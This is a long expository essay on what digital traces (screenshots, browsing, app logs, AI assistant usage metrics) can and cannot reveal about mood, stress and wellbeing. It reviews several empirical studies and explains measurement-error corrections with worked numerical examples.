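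Screenshots capture whatever is on the screen, including pages behind a password. In *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms*, Kelly, Chi and colleagues (2026) captured the phone screens of 145 American adults every five seconds for up to a year, collecting 111 million screenshots. The participants answered questionnaires about depression and anxiety every two weeks. A computer-vision model rated each image from negative to positive and from calm to exciting.

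When the content on a person's screen was one standard deviation more negative than usual for her, her next depression score was 0.36 points higher on a scale from 0 to 60 (P = 0.028). Anxiety showed no such main effect. For both outcomes, negative content was associated with more symptoms mainly when it was also calm. People whose screen content was generally more negative than other people's were not measurably more depressed.

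Kelly and colleagues conclude that short-term fluctuations matter and average exposure does not, but their evidence about average exposure is weak. With 145 people, the standard error of the between-person estimate was 2.28 points, so the data are compatible with a difference of four points in either direction, more than ten times the within-person effect. Although the study had plenty of data about each person, it had few people to compare, so it may have missed a difference like the one Kelly and Sharot found.

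The model behind the within-person result does not adjust for how depressed the person was at the previous questionnaire. If a man's mood drops on the second day of a fortnight and he then looks at gloomy content for twelve days, his browsing will predict his next score even if it did not affect his mood.

The accuracy of the model's ratings of what people saw is also doubtful. In an earlier validation on screenshots, the intraclass correlation between its ratings and human ratings was 0.61 for how exciting an image was, but only 0.40 for how positive or negative it was. The model works from visual features such as faces, scenes and objects, and a screen showing a message that ends a friendship looks much like one showing a message about parking. Conversations with an assistant are also nearly all text.

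### Which comes first, the mood or the browsing

The correlations so far don't show whether reading negative pages lowers people's mood or people in a low mood choose negative pages. Kelly and Sharot first looked at the order of events and found that participants who felt worse before a session read slightly more negative pages during it. Those who read more negative pages also felt worse afterwards, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had felt before. This suggests that both may be true, but a third factor, such as a phone call with bad news during the session, could still explain the second result.

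They then ran an experiment with 102 people. One group read two very negative pages, and the other read two neutral ones. The first group felt worse afterwards. Group membership explained about 15% of the variance in mood that the other predictors did not, which was large compared with any effect in the logs. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes. In the group that had read the negative pages, 3.4% of the words on the pages they chose were strongly negative, compared with 2.6% in the other group (P = 0.026).

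Kelly and Sharot see this as evidence of a loop, in which negative content lowers mood and low mood leads to more negative content. The claim that negative content lowers mood is convincing, though unsurprising. But curiosity could also explain why people go on to more negative content, since someone who has just read about a murder may look up the suspect whatever her mood. To separate mood from topic, the researchers would have had to lower people's mood in some other way, such as with sad music, and then let them browse.

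The groups were also not strictly randomised. The researchers ran the two conditions within 35 minutes of each other, with identical recruitment advertisements, and participants did not know there were two. This probably made the groups similar, but did not guarantee it as random assignment would. The analysis excluded 37 of the original 139 participants because they had not supplied enough readable pages. These exclusions came after participants had read the assigned pages, so they could have made the groups less comparable.

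In a final pair of studies, researchers tried to change what people read. Participants saw three search results for the same query, and one group also saw a label next to each result showing whether the page tends to make people feel better or worse. People with labels chose fewer negative pages (P = 0.043), but again the researchers had not randomised the groups. In a follow-up, all 200 participants saw the labels, and they felt better after choosing positive pages than after choosing negative ones. Because the follow-up had no group without labels, it cannot show that the labels improved anyone's mood. People who already felt better may have picked the positive pages.

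The experiments changed mood for minutes, whereas the correlations of 0.13 involve symptoms that last for weeks or longer. Kelly and Sharot hope that small changes in mood add up over time, but did not test this. Even if the changes do add up, a strong effect in an experiment is compatible with a weak correlation in a log. Reading something awful makes most people feel worse for a while, but people also feel bad because of their jobs, health and families, and the pages they open are a small part of the cause.

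### Whether a phone beats knowing someone's average

Correlations also don't show how well a log could estimate one person's stress at a particular moment. *Smartphone-Tracked Digital Markers of Momentary Subjective Stress in College Students* (Aalbers, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 224 Dutch students. Five times a day, for up to 60 days spread over four months, the students rated how stressed and how relaxed they felt. They completed 44,381 of these short surveys, about 200 each, while an app on their Android phones logged which other apps they used.

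The researchers trained three kinds of machine-learning model to predict the ratings. The inputs included the minutes spent on each type of app in the past hour, estimates of when and how long the student had slept, and the time and date. To see whether general patterns held for new people, they trained the models on four fifths of the students and tested them on the rest.

For the typical student, the correlation between predicted and reported stress was between 0.15 and 0.19, depending on the model. A simple rule that uses no phone data and always predicts the student's own average was about as accurate. On the seven-point scale, this rule was off by 0.83 points for the typical student, and the models were off by 0.84. For 200 of the 224 students, or 89%, the simple rule was more accurate than all three models.

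A correlation of 0.19 means that the predictions share less than 4% of their variance with the ratings, which is too little to noticeably reduce the errors. Some of that shared variance did not come from the phone's record of behaviour. The most important inputs included the hour of the day and whether the country was in a Covid lockdown, neither of which requires tracking the student.

The simple rule beat the models without an unfair advantage, because Aalbers and colleagues had subtracted each student's average from the ratings before training. The models only had to predict whether a student was more or less stressed than usual. A real detector would not have a student's average unless she had first reported how she felt. The researchers say accuracy would have to improve before clinical use, but they think the correlations suggest that logs could help where no self-reports or physiological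 data exist. That may be right for the average of a large group, but the logs added almost nothing to predictions of an individual student's stress on a particular afternoon.

The sample was unusual because it consisted of students with Android phones at one university during a pandemic. Newer models might extract more from the same data, but they could not recover what the students did inside each app because the logs did not record it.

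### The same trace in different people

General patterns may also fail because people react to stress differently. One student messages her friends when an exam is close, and another stops replying. If both kinds of student are equally common, time on messaging apps will have no average relation to stress, even though it changes with each student's stress. The opposite effects cancel out, as in the earlier example of two uses of an assistant, but here they occur in different people.

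In the screenshot study, Kelly and colleagues estimated how much the relation between negative content and depression varied from person to person. The average slope was −0.36, where a minus sign means that more negative content went with more symptoms, but the standard deviation of the slopes was 1.74. If the slopes are normally distributed, about 42% of people have a slope above zero. For them, with the rest of the model held at its average, more negative content than usual went with fewer symptoms.

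The average does not justify telling a participant that gloomy content goes with worse weeks for her, because the chance that this is true is only about 58%. Kelly and colleagues nevertheless suggest that phones could alert users when negative, calm content builds up during the day. Even if the average were exactly right, such an alert would be wrong for a large minority of users. Some of them may like sad films when they feel well, or read about illness when they have the energy to deal with it.

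Aalbers and colleagues also trained a separate model for each student, which allows for traces meaning different things in different people. They trained each model on the first 80% of the student's ratings and tested it on the last 20%. In these models, more time on social apps went with higher predicted stress for some students and lower for others, while later hours of the day mostly went with lower predicted stress.

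The best of the three personal models was more accurate than the student's average for 50% of students, and the other two were more accurate for 34% and 40%. At least one of the three was more accurate for 80% of students, but this comparison gives the models three attempts against one, and the most accurate model is known only after the test. The typical correlation between predicted and reported stress was between 0.00 and 0.09, lower than for the general models.

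The opposite signs are therefore uncertain too. The researchers took them from each student's personal model, and a model that predicts no better than an average may have learned mostly noise. With weak relations and limited ratings, some students would show a positive sign and others a negative one even if messaging meant the same for everybody. The students' lives also changed during the four months, so a pattern from the first weeks may no longer have held in the last ones.

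A personal model also requires the answers that a log is supposed to replace. To learn whether the invented participant shops for lamps because she is tense or because she has relaxed, a researcher would have to ask her how she feels on many evenings, both when she shops for lamps and when she doesn't. The Dutch students answered about 200 times each, and for half of them the best kind of personal model predicted no better than the student's own average.

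## What measurement error does to an estimated effect

Random error in the logs weakens an association, which is why Kelly and Sharot expected the true relation between negative browsing and symptoms to be stronger than their correlations of 0.13. Other kinds of error can inflate an association, reverse its sign or create one where none exists.

### Random error in the logged hours

Suppose that each weekly hour with an assistant raises a person's stress score by β points:

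S = c + βX + e

Here X is the true number of hours, and e is everything else that affects stress and is unrelated to X. The log shows W = X + U, where U is random error that averages zero and is unrelated to X and e. If a researcher regresses stress on the logged hours, the slope is

Cov(W, S) / Var(W) = β × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(U)]

The error is unrelated to stress, so it adds nothing to the covariance, but it adds to the variance of the logged hours. The fraction on the right is the log's reliability, so the slope is the true effect multiplied by the reliability. With β = 0.10 and a reliability of 0.6, the researcher will find 0.06 on average. Statisticians call this attenuation. It happens because some of the people with the most logged hours are in that group only because of error in the log. Their true use is closer to average, and so is their stress.

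Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls this the "Iron Law of Econometrics". He cites a review of research on schooling and earnings in which the shrinkage was often 25 to 33%. This kind of error can hide an effect, but if the true effect is zero, the slope stays at zero.

The law describes the average over many repetitions of a study. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) warn in *Reflection on modern methods* against applying it to a single result. In a small, noisy study, an estimate is statistically significant only if it is large. Significant findings from such studies can therefore overstate the true effect, even though noise shrinks the average estimate.

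### Random error in the stress score

Now suppose the hours are exact and the stress score contains random error V. The covariance of X with S + V is the same as with S, so the slope is still β on average, but the added scatter around the line makes the estimate less precise. If use explains very little of the variance in stress, the confidence interval widens by a factor of 1/√reliability. Carnegie Mellon's page gives an alpha of 0.78 for the ten-item stress scale. With that reliability, the interval is 13% wider, and the study needs about 28% more participants to make up for it.

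When both measures contain unrelated random errors, only the errors in the log shrink the slope, but the errors in both measures shrink the correlation. The observed correlation is the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.78, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.14.

Error in the stress score can still bias the slope if it is systematic. In their paper on the correction software *mecor*, Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021) write the recorded score as θ₀ + θ₁S + U. If people avoid the ends of the scale, so that their answers rise by only 0.8 points for each one-point rise in true stress, then θ₁ is 0.8 and the estimated slope shrinks by a fifth.

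Sorting people into high-stress and low-stress groups also changes the result, because a random error can put someone in the wrong one. Hausman describes simulations with yes-or-no outcomes in which misclassifying as few as 2% of cases caused significant bias, even in large samples.

### Logs that record only part of the use

If a log records half of everyone's hours, a person with ten logged hours really has twenty. The slope per logged hour is then 2β, although the correlation with stress is unchanged. In general, if the log records a share k of the hours plus random error, the slope is

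β × k × Var(X) / [k² × Var(X) + Var(U)]

Suppose Var(X) is 8 and k is 0.5. Without random error, the slope is twice the true effect. With an error variance of 2, the two distortions cancel and the slope is correct. With an error variance of 6, the slope is half the true effect. A researcher who knows only that the log is incomplete and noisy can't tell whether the slope is too large, correct, or too small.

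In practice, the share of hours that the log records varies between people. Suppose the log records all the hours of half the participants and 40% of the hours of the rest, regardless of how much they use the assistant. If participants average two hours a day with a standard deviation of one hour, the estimated slope is 26% too small. If they average half an hour with the same standard deviation, because a few people use the assistant a lot, the estimated slope is 16% too large.

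The estimated effect can change sign if the logs capture a smaller share of heavy users' time. Suppose one woman uses an assistant for an hour a day, all on a tracked laptop, and another uses it for four hours, with only half an hour on a tracked laptop. If each hour raises stress by 0.1 points, the second woman is 0.3 points more stressed, but her logged use is half an hour lower. Comparing the two gives a slope of −0.6 points per logged hour.

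### Why studies of change suffer more

Suppose the variance of monthly logged hours has three parts: 8 from stable differences between people, 2 from real changes within a person, and 1 from random error. The reliability of the logged hours is then (8 + 2)/(8 + 2 + 1) = 0.91, which most researchers would consider excellent.

A study of within-person associations compares each month with the person's own average. This removes the between-person variance of 8 but leaves the error variance of 1, so the reliability falls to 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67. If the true effect is 0.12 points per hour both between and within people, an analysis of the pooled monthly figures will give an estimate of about 0.11, while the within-person analysis will give 0.08. A researcher might wrongly conclude that part of the association came from differences between people.

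Economists had the same problem with repeated surveys of firms and workers. Griliches and Hausman show in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data* that comparing neighbouring periods usually makes it worse, because real changes tend to last. Suppose a person's real deviations from her average have a correlation of 0.5 from one month to the next. The difference between two neighbouring months has a variance of 2 from real change and 2 from error, so the slope is 0.06. If the months are far enough apart that the deviations are uncorrelated, the difference has a variance of 4 from real change and 2 from error, so the slope is 0.08.

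Griliches and Hausman use such discrepancies to estimate the true effect. A slope multiplied by the variance of the hours gives a covariance, and the error adds the same 2 to both variances, so subtracting one comparison from the other removes it:

(0.08 × 6 − 0.06 × 4) / (6 − 4) = 0.12

This needs several months of data but no outside record of true use. It works only if errors in different months are unrelated and the effect is the same over short and long gaps.

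Constant errors, by contrast, cancel out in studies of change. If a log misses exactly three hours of phone use every week, the participant's weekly average is also three hours too low, so subtracting that average from each week's total removes the error. This within-person analysis does not remove random noise, or the error that arises when a participant buys a second phone halfway through the study and the log doesn't record it.

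Mood ratings show the same difference in reliability. Limberger, Störkel and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing affective states in everyday life*, analysed the ratings of 353 people aged 18 to 28 in Germany, who answered about 85 times each over a week. Five mood scales had a reliability of 0.98 to 0.99 for differences between people's averages, which were each based on dozens of ratings, but 0.68 to 0.77 for changes from moment to moment.

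The average score on the scale for negative feelings was only 6.5 out of 100. For the item "suspicious", 31% of participants gave the same answer every time. A healthy sample like this one has little negative mood to explain, however good the log is.

This error mainly makes estimates less precise when mood is the outcome, but it shrinks the estimated slope when researchers use mood to predict later browsing. A test of whether mood predicts browsing better than browsing predicts mood therefore partly reflects which one they measured better.

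### When the error depends on how the person feels

Differential error is error whose size or direction depends on the outcome. Suppose the invented participant uses her assistant for two hours every day and this has no effect on her. She does 80% of this on her tracked laptop on calm days, but only 40% on stressed days, when she lies down with her phone.

| Day | True use | Share on the laptop | Logged use | Stress rating |
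|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2 hours | 80% | 1.6 hours | 3 |
| Stressed | 2 hours | 40% | 0.8 hours | 5 |

The log shows 0.8 hours less use on days when she is two points more stressed, so the estimated slope is −2.5 points of stress per hour of use. The assistant appears to reduce her stress substantially, though it has no effect. Even if she used it for three hours on stressed days, the log would still show only 1.2 hours, and her use would appear to fall when it had risen. Comparing her own days with each other doesn't help, because her choice of device changes with her stress.

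This error is easy to overlook because the tracker works the same way whatever her mood. Van Smeden and colleagues call it a myth that error can't be differential if researchers measure the exposure without knowing the outcome. In their example, a study asks people about diseases in their family before anyone falls ill. People with a strong family history remember it more accurately, and they are also more likely to fall ill later.

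Researchers can also create differential error by dividing people into light and heavy users. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, explain that people near the boundary are the most likely to be put in the wrong group. A light user misclassified as heavy therefore probably uses the assistant more than most light users. If use affects stress, her stress is also likely to differ from theirs, so the misclassification is related to the outcome even though the error in her hours was random.

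Logs have an advantage over questionnaires because their errors are less likely to come from habits, such as exaggeration, that also distort reported stress. *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure* (2018) develops a correction for errors that the two measures share, and notes that most earlier versions of regression calibration did not address them.

### Why a larger sample does not help

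A larger sample brings the estimate closer to the value that the flawed measure would give for the whole population. With a reliability of 0.6 and a true effect of 0.10, that value is 0.06 whether the study has a thousand participants or a million, though the larger study has a narrower interval around it.

More participants restore lost precision, but Van Smeden and colleagues cite estimates that a study may need a sample fifty or more times as large when reliability is low.

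Nor can a larger sample reveal how much error there is. Suppose a huge study finds that logged hours have a variance of 10 and a covariance of 1 with stress. Each row of this table fits those figures:

| Variance of true use | Variance of error | Reliability | Effect per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Lecture slides from the University of Toronto show that there are infinitely many such rows. More data of the same kind would only make the estimates of the 10 and the 1 more precise. To choose between the rows, the researcher needs different information, such as a second measure of use.

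### Errors in control variables

Researchers usually adjust for things that could affect both use and stress, but adjusting for a noisy measure removes only part of the confounding. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows this with a simulation of 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to about zero, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales seemed to predict deaths 92% of the time.

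Loneliness could play the part of heat in a study of assistants. Suppose that lonely people use assistants more and are more stressed, but that use has no effect on stress. Write L for loneliness, L* for the questionnaire score, and β_L for the effect of loneliness on stress. After adjustment for L*, the slope for logged use is

β_L × Cov(L, X) × Var(error in L*) / [Var(L*) × Var(W) − Cov(L, X)²]

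The Toronto slides leave out the subtracted term, but this matters little unless loneliness and use are closely related. Suppose true loneliness and true use each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.3, and both are measured with a reliability of 0.8. Suppose also that each unit of loneliness adds 4 points of stress and that use has no effect on stress. Without adjustment for loneliness, one unit of measured use is associated with 0.96 more points of stress. Adjusting for the loneliness score reduces this to 0.20, so about a fifth of the confounding remains. The slope would fall to zero only if the loneliness score had no error.

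A leftover of 0.20 points is small, but it will be statistically significant in a large study. The Toronto slides report simulations in which both measures had a reliability of 0.90, the two underlying variables correlated at 0.75, and the control explained a quarter of the outcome. The false positive rate rose from 6% with 50 people to 41% with 1,000. When the correlation was 0.25, the rate with 1,000 people was only 7%, so the risk of a false positive depends on how closely use and the confounder are related. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a rate of 25% for a study of 30,000 people when the correlations are only 0.2 and the reliabilities are 0.8.

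Weighting people so that heavy and light users have the same average loneliness score does not avoid the problem either, because their actual loneliness can still differ. *Covariate balancing with measurement error* (2024) found large bias in one such method when it was used without accounting for measurement error.

A within-person analysis removes stable confounders without measuring them, but it lowers reliability and doesn't remove confounding by loneliness that changes from month to month. Random assignment removes both kinds of confounding, because chance alone then determines who uses the assistant more.

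### Regression calibration

The most common correction starts with a validation sample, a group of participants for whom the researcher knows both the logged and the true hours. For time spent with one particular assistant, the provider's usage log might come close enough to the truth. Keogh and White describe the steps:

1. In the validation sample, regress true hours on logged hours and on every control variable in the stress model.
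2. Use this equation to predict the true hours of everyone in the study.
3. Regress stress on the predicted hours and the control variables.

In a linear model with only one mismeasured variable, this gives the same result as dividing the original slope by λ, the coefficient of logged hours in step 1. If the slope is 0.06 and λ is 0.6, the corrected effect is 0.10. If their standard errors are 0.02 and 0.1, the standard error of the effect rises from 0.02 to about 0.037 after correction, giving a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.17. The corrected estimate is right on average, but the correction doesn't strengthen the evidence for an effect.

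*Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) warns of problems when a control variable is a step on the path from exposure to outcome. Hours of sleep would be an example if late conversations with an assistant made people sleep less and the lost sleep made them stressed.

The correction depends on the error being non-differential, meaning that once the true hours are known, the logged hours provide no further information about stress. This assumption is false in the example of the laptop and the phone, and the correction makes the estimate far worse. Suppose the participant's true use varies around two hours with a standard deviation of 12 minutes, unrelated to her stress, and half her days are stressful. The true effect is zero, but the uncorrected slope is about −2.3 points per hour on a scale from 1 to 7. Because λ is about 0.14, the corrected slope is about −17 points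 per hour.

Researchers who borrow λ from another study must also assume that it holds in their own. Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction*, examine violations of this assumption, which bias the corrected estimate. A tracker with an error variance of 1 has a reliability of 0.89 in a population whose true use has a variance of 8, but 0.67 among students whose true use has a variance of only 2. For the same reason, a λ from comparisons between people would undercorrect a within-person slope.

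When the true hours are unknown, researchers can estimate the log's reliability by regressing the second month's log on the first. But if a woman's phone is untracked in both months, both logs miss her phone use, which makes the log look more reliable than it is.

Other methods allow for differential error. Keogh and White describe multiple imputation, which treats true use as missing data and fills it in several times, taking each person's outcome into account. The validation sample must include both stressed and calm people so that researchers can estimate how the error differs between them.

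### Simulation-extrapolation

A researcher who knows or assumes the variance of the error can correct the slope by first making the data worse. She adds artificial noise to the logged hours, records how far the slope falls, and follows the curve back to the point where there would be no error. In the earlier within-person example, with an error variance of 1, the results would be:

| Total error variance | Slope |
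|---|---|
| 1 (the original log) | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.048 |

Following the exact curve back to zero error gives the true effect, 0.12. In practice, the researcher doesn't know the exact curve, and a quadratic through these three points gives 0.108. The result also depends on the error variance she assumes. If she believes it is 0.5, even the exact curve gives only 0.096.

*Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* points out that, without validation data, both methods need only an assumed error variance, taken from the literature or from experts. That makes them easy to apply, but the accuracy of the correction depends on the assumed variance, and both methods address only random error.

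Dividing an estimated effect by the reliability of the measure can be enough to correct for measurement error. In *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), a method tested on synthetic data recovered 81 to 88% of the effect, and dividing by the reliability was an effective correction for the main outcome. According to the paper, this division may overcorrect when the relation is strongly non-linear.

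### Latent-variable models

A latent-variable model treats true use as what two or more imperfect measures have in common. To choose among the three possible effects in the earlier table, the researcher could add a questionnaire about use. If the questionnaire's errors are unrelated to the log's errors and to stress, and both measures use the same scale, the covariance between the questionnaire and the log equals the variance of true use. A covariance of 5 would identify the middle row, where the reliability is 0.5 and the effect is 0.2.

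The Toronto slides recommend making the two sets of measurements as independent as possible, with different staff, places and methods. In their example, a doctor's surgery estimates body fat with a tape and calipers, and a laboratory does it by submerging the person in a tank. Two browser plug-ins on the same laptop would not meet this standard, because neither would record phone use.

A log and a questionnaire are more independent, but the multitrait-multimethod results of Cernat and colleagues suggest that they may not measure the same behaviour. If the two barely correlate, the estimate also becomes unstable because calculating it involves dividing by a number close to zero. If stressed people overstate their use, the questionnaire's error is related to the outcome, which violates an assumption of the simple model.

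Westfall and Yarkoni recommend models that allow for measurement error in control variables. Such a model can keep false positives near 5% when the loneliness score is noisy, but it often needs a surprisingly large sample to detect a real effect.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

A researcher who doesn't know the size of the error can still calculate what different errors would imply. If the error is purely random, the true slope lies between the ordinary slope and the inverse of the slope from regressing hours on stress. Hausman notes that the lower bound divided by the upper one equals R², the share of variance the regression explains. With a correlation of 0.13, R² is 0.017 and the upper bound is 59 times the lower one. The bounds are correct but too wide to be useful for associations as weak as those in browsing studies. If the error is related to the other causes of stress, there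 are no bounds.

A sensitivity analysis tries out specific assumptions. Suppose the slope is 0.06, and logs from two months have a correlation of 0.8. Keogh and White show how to vary the correlation between the errors in the two months and the amount by which the record rises with each true hour:

| Correlation between the errors | Recorded hours per true hour | Corrected slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.075 |
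| 0.5 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.070 |

The third correction makes the slope smaller because incomplete recording had inflated it more than random error had shrunk it. The range from 0.05 to 0.10 is narrow enough to be useful, but it covers only the errors the researcher thought to include and doesn't account for sampling error. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* recommends such an analysis whenever the reference measure in a calibration is itself imperfect.

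### The wrong construct

All these corrections assume that there is a true value that the log measures imperfectly. Van Smeden and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and say it may be less reasonable for things like complex diseases. If researchers use total hours to study whether confiding in an assistant makes people lonelier, even a perfect correction gives only the effect of total hours. The monthly logs may agree closely and a validation sample may confirm the recorded hours, but neither result shows how much of that time people spent confiding. If the effects of helpful and harmful uses cancel out in the total, the estimated slope is zero, and dividing it by the reliability doesn't change it.

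A similar problem arises when researchers use the log in place of the stress score. Suppose they count late-night sessions as a sign of stress, and then test whether the assistant causes stress. Their proxy P depends on stress, but also directly on how much people use the assistant:

P = a + θS + δX + U

If true use X is unrelated to the other causes of stress and to U, regressing P on X gives a slope of θβ + δ. When the assistant has no effect on stress, β is zero, but the slope is still δ. For example, people who use an assistant more will have more late-night sessions, even if they are content.

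Random assignment does not remove δ, because giving people an assistant increases their sessions directly. *Measurement Error in Continuous Endpoints in Randomised Trials* (2018) proposes a corrected estimate for trials in which the error differs between the groups. To use it here, researchers would have to ask some people in each group, with and without the assistant, how stressed they feel, and use the answers to estimate how the proxy relates to stress in that group.

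## What the amount of assistant use says about wellbeing

A company that runs an AI assistant can measure messages sent, minutes spent, days active and the return rate without asking its users anything. The return rate is the share of users who come back within a set time, such as a week. High use can mean that people like the product or that they depend on it, and either reading can be right for some users and wrong for others.

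| What the log shows | Satisfaction | Need | Habit | Failed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 messages in a day | Enjoys writing a story with the assistant | Keeps asking whether a lump could be cancer | Comments on whatever is on television | Rewords one request about a spreadsheet |
| 90 minutes in a day | Practises Italian | Talks about a break-up until two in the morning | Chats on the train in both directions | Corrects code that still won't run |
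| 28 active days in a month | Likes the recipes | Has nobody else to talk to | Asks what to wear every morning | Returns daily to the same tax problem |
| Back within a week | The last answer helped | A new worry has come up | Opens the app without thinking | The last answer was wrong |

Failed answers can also cause heavy use. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 26 students submitted ChatGPT conversations over two weeks and described how each had gone. Of the 194 conversations analysed, 30.0% of those with several user messages failed, compared with 12.0% of those with only one. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user messages, and the others 3.12. Hard tasks probably need more messages and also fail more often, so the assistant's mistakes may not explain the whole difference. The students also chose which conversations to submit. Still, a company that measured success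 by message count would have scored the failed conversations about twice as high as the others, on average.

Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, also found that each additional turn in a conversation was associated with a lower user rating, by about 0.08 points on a five-point scale, across about 2,100 conversations. The pattern depended on the task. People who wanted help with a fault valued efficiency, while people who were brainstorming could be satisfied with a long, winding conversation.

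Failed requests can also reduce use. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) describes users who reworded a request several times and then abruptly gave up. Attachment can make conversations longer. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued more than twice as long after a message in which the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages.

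A decline in use is just as ambiguous. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week study of a nutrition chatbot, messages, conversations and days of use fell in every group. A company that took less use to mean less need would have concluded that every group was improving.

### What a provider's log adds and leaves out

A usage log covers an account on every device, so when the invented participant can't sleep and switches to her phone, her use no longer appears to drop.

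But the log leaves out people's use of other assistants. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) surveyed 116 people who used both their university's chatbot and ChatGPT. Of these, 19% used ChatGPT several times a day and another 28% several times a week, while the most common answer for the university's chatbot was several times a month. The university's log could therefore make a frequent user of AI look like an occasional one. People used both chatbots for much the same tasks, such as improving a text, so they could easily switch between them. Each log would then show a change in the amount of use.

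Usage logs also omit the rest of the person's day. Ninety minutes with an assistant may replace television or dinner with a friend, and which one it replaces could matter more for wellbeing than the conversation itself. If a couple shares an account, her use for coursework and his for insomnia look like one person's heavy use.

### More intensive use and companionship on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. All had used it for more than a month and talked to at least three characters, so the study left out people who had tried it briefly and lost interest. Of these users, 237 also donated chat histories, which contained 4,664 conversations and 464,687 messages. The supplement to the version published in *Nature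 Human Behaviour* in 2026 also lists 237 donors, although a Stanford University news article (2026) reports 244.

The researchers measured wellbeing as the average of six ratings, from 1 to 7, of life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. Overall, people who used the service more intensively tended to report higher wellbeing. But "intensity" is a questionnaire score, even in the analysis of the donated chats. One of its seven items is minutes of use per day, another is the number of chatbots with which the person could discuss private matters, and the other five are ratings of agreement with statements such as "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots."

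Cheerful people may agree with such statements more readily, which would produce a positive association even if they spent no more time on the service. Zhang and colleagues got consistent results when they separated behaviour from attitudes, but the behaviour measures were also self-reported. The result therefore can't show whether a provider's count of minutes or messages would be associated with higher wellbeing.

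People who used the service mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower on wellbeing than others with the same intensity of use (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). The paper calls its coefficients standardised, but the model's intercept of 4.57 suggests that wellbeing was left on its 1 to 7 scale, in which case the difference would be about half a point.

The gap was larger among intensive users. It would be natural to conclude that companionship users felt worse the more intensively they used the service, but the coefficients do not show this. Among people with other main purposes, one more unit of intensity went with 0.30 more points of wellbeing. For companionship users, the model changes this slope by −0.31:

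0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

Companionship users reported about the same wellbeing whether they used the service a little or a lot. The gap between them and everyone else grew with heavier use because wellbeing rose among everyone else. The result for self-disclosure, meaning willingness to tell chatbots personal things, was more worrying. Its slope for companionship users was 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30, so those more willing to confide reported lower wellbeing.

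### Three ways of identifying companionship

Zhang and colleagues identified companionship in three ways. They asked for each person's main purpose for using chatbots, used a language model to classify the keywords people gave to describe their relationship with chatbots, and used language models to summarise and classify the donated conversations.

| Source | How common companionship was | Association with wellbeing | Change in that association per unit of intensity |
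|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose, one choice from a list | 11.8% of respondents | −0.48 | −0.31 (P = 0.014) |
| Keywords such as "friend" or "partner" | 51.0% of respondents | −0.32 | +0.01 (P = 0.93) |
| Donated conversations | 92.9% of donors had at least one | −0.27 | −0.13 (P = 0.14) |

The three associations with wellbeing differ in size partly because the first two compare groups of people, while the last is based on the share of a donor's conversations. All three are negative, so the link probably doesn't depend on one odd definition. The intensity finding is much less certain, because it was significant only for people's stated main purpose.

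Several things could also explain the large differences in how common companionship was. Someone who uses Character.AI mainly for fun may still call a character a friend. People may also misjudge their own use. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), only 12 of 52 people who donated their AI histories correctly named their most frequent kind of use, and participants underestimated how often they asked subjective, personal questions. But reading the conversations can also give the wrong answer, because a love scene in a fantasy adventure may be companionship for one user and just part of the story for another.

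Whichever definition is best, an overall count of use ignores its purpose. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between how often they used generative AI and their depressive symptoms (β = −0.016). Students who used it more for finding information or translating tended to report slightly fewer symptoms, while those who used it more for writing assistance, programming or companionship tended to report slightly more. These associations were tiny, all below 0.1 in size, but they resemble the earlier invented example in which chores and long talks cancelled out.

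### Who donated their chats

About a fifth of the respondents donated their chats for an extra 20 dollars. These donors had lower wellbeing than the others, were more often single, had used the service for longer and were more willing to confide in chatbots. They also scored lower on intensity according to the supplement's table and caption, although a sentence beside the table reports the opposite. A researcher with only the donated logs would have seen a group of users who were less happy than the respondents as a whole.

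The positive association between intensity and wellbeing was also absent in the analysis of the donated chats, where the estimate was −0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.27 to 0.12). For this analysis, Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman model, which estimates how likely each person is to donate and uses this to correct the wellbeing equation. But their donation equation includes only time on the service, gender, age and relationship status, and omits intensity and self-disclosure, which both predicted donation. All of its variables also appear in the wellbeing equation, so the correction depends heavily on the assumed distribution of the errors.

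Donors could also choose which conversations to share and could remove sensitive passages. Even a simple count of their messages may therefore be too low, probably most often for people who wanted to keep something private.

### Whether low wellbeing comes first

The survey measured use and wellbeing at the same time, so it cannot support the claim in Stanford University's article that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse." People who feel lonely may look for company on Character.AI, and this reverse causation would produce the same correlation.

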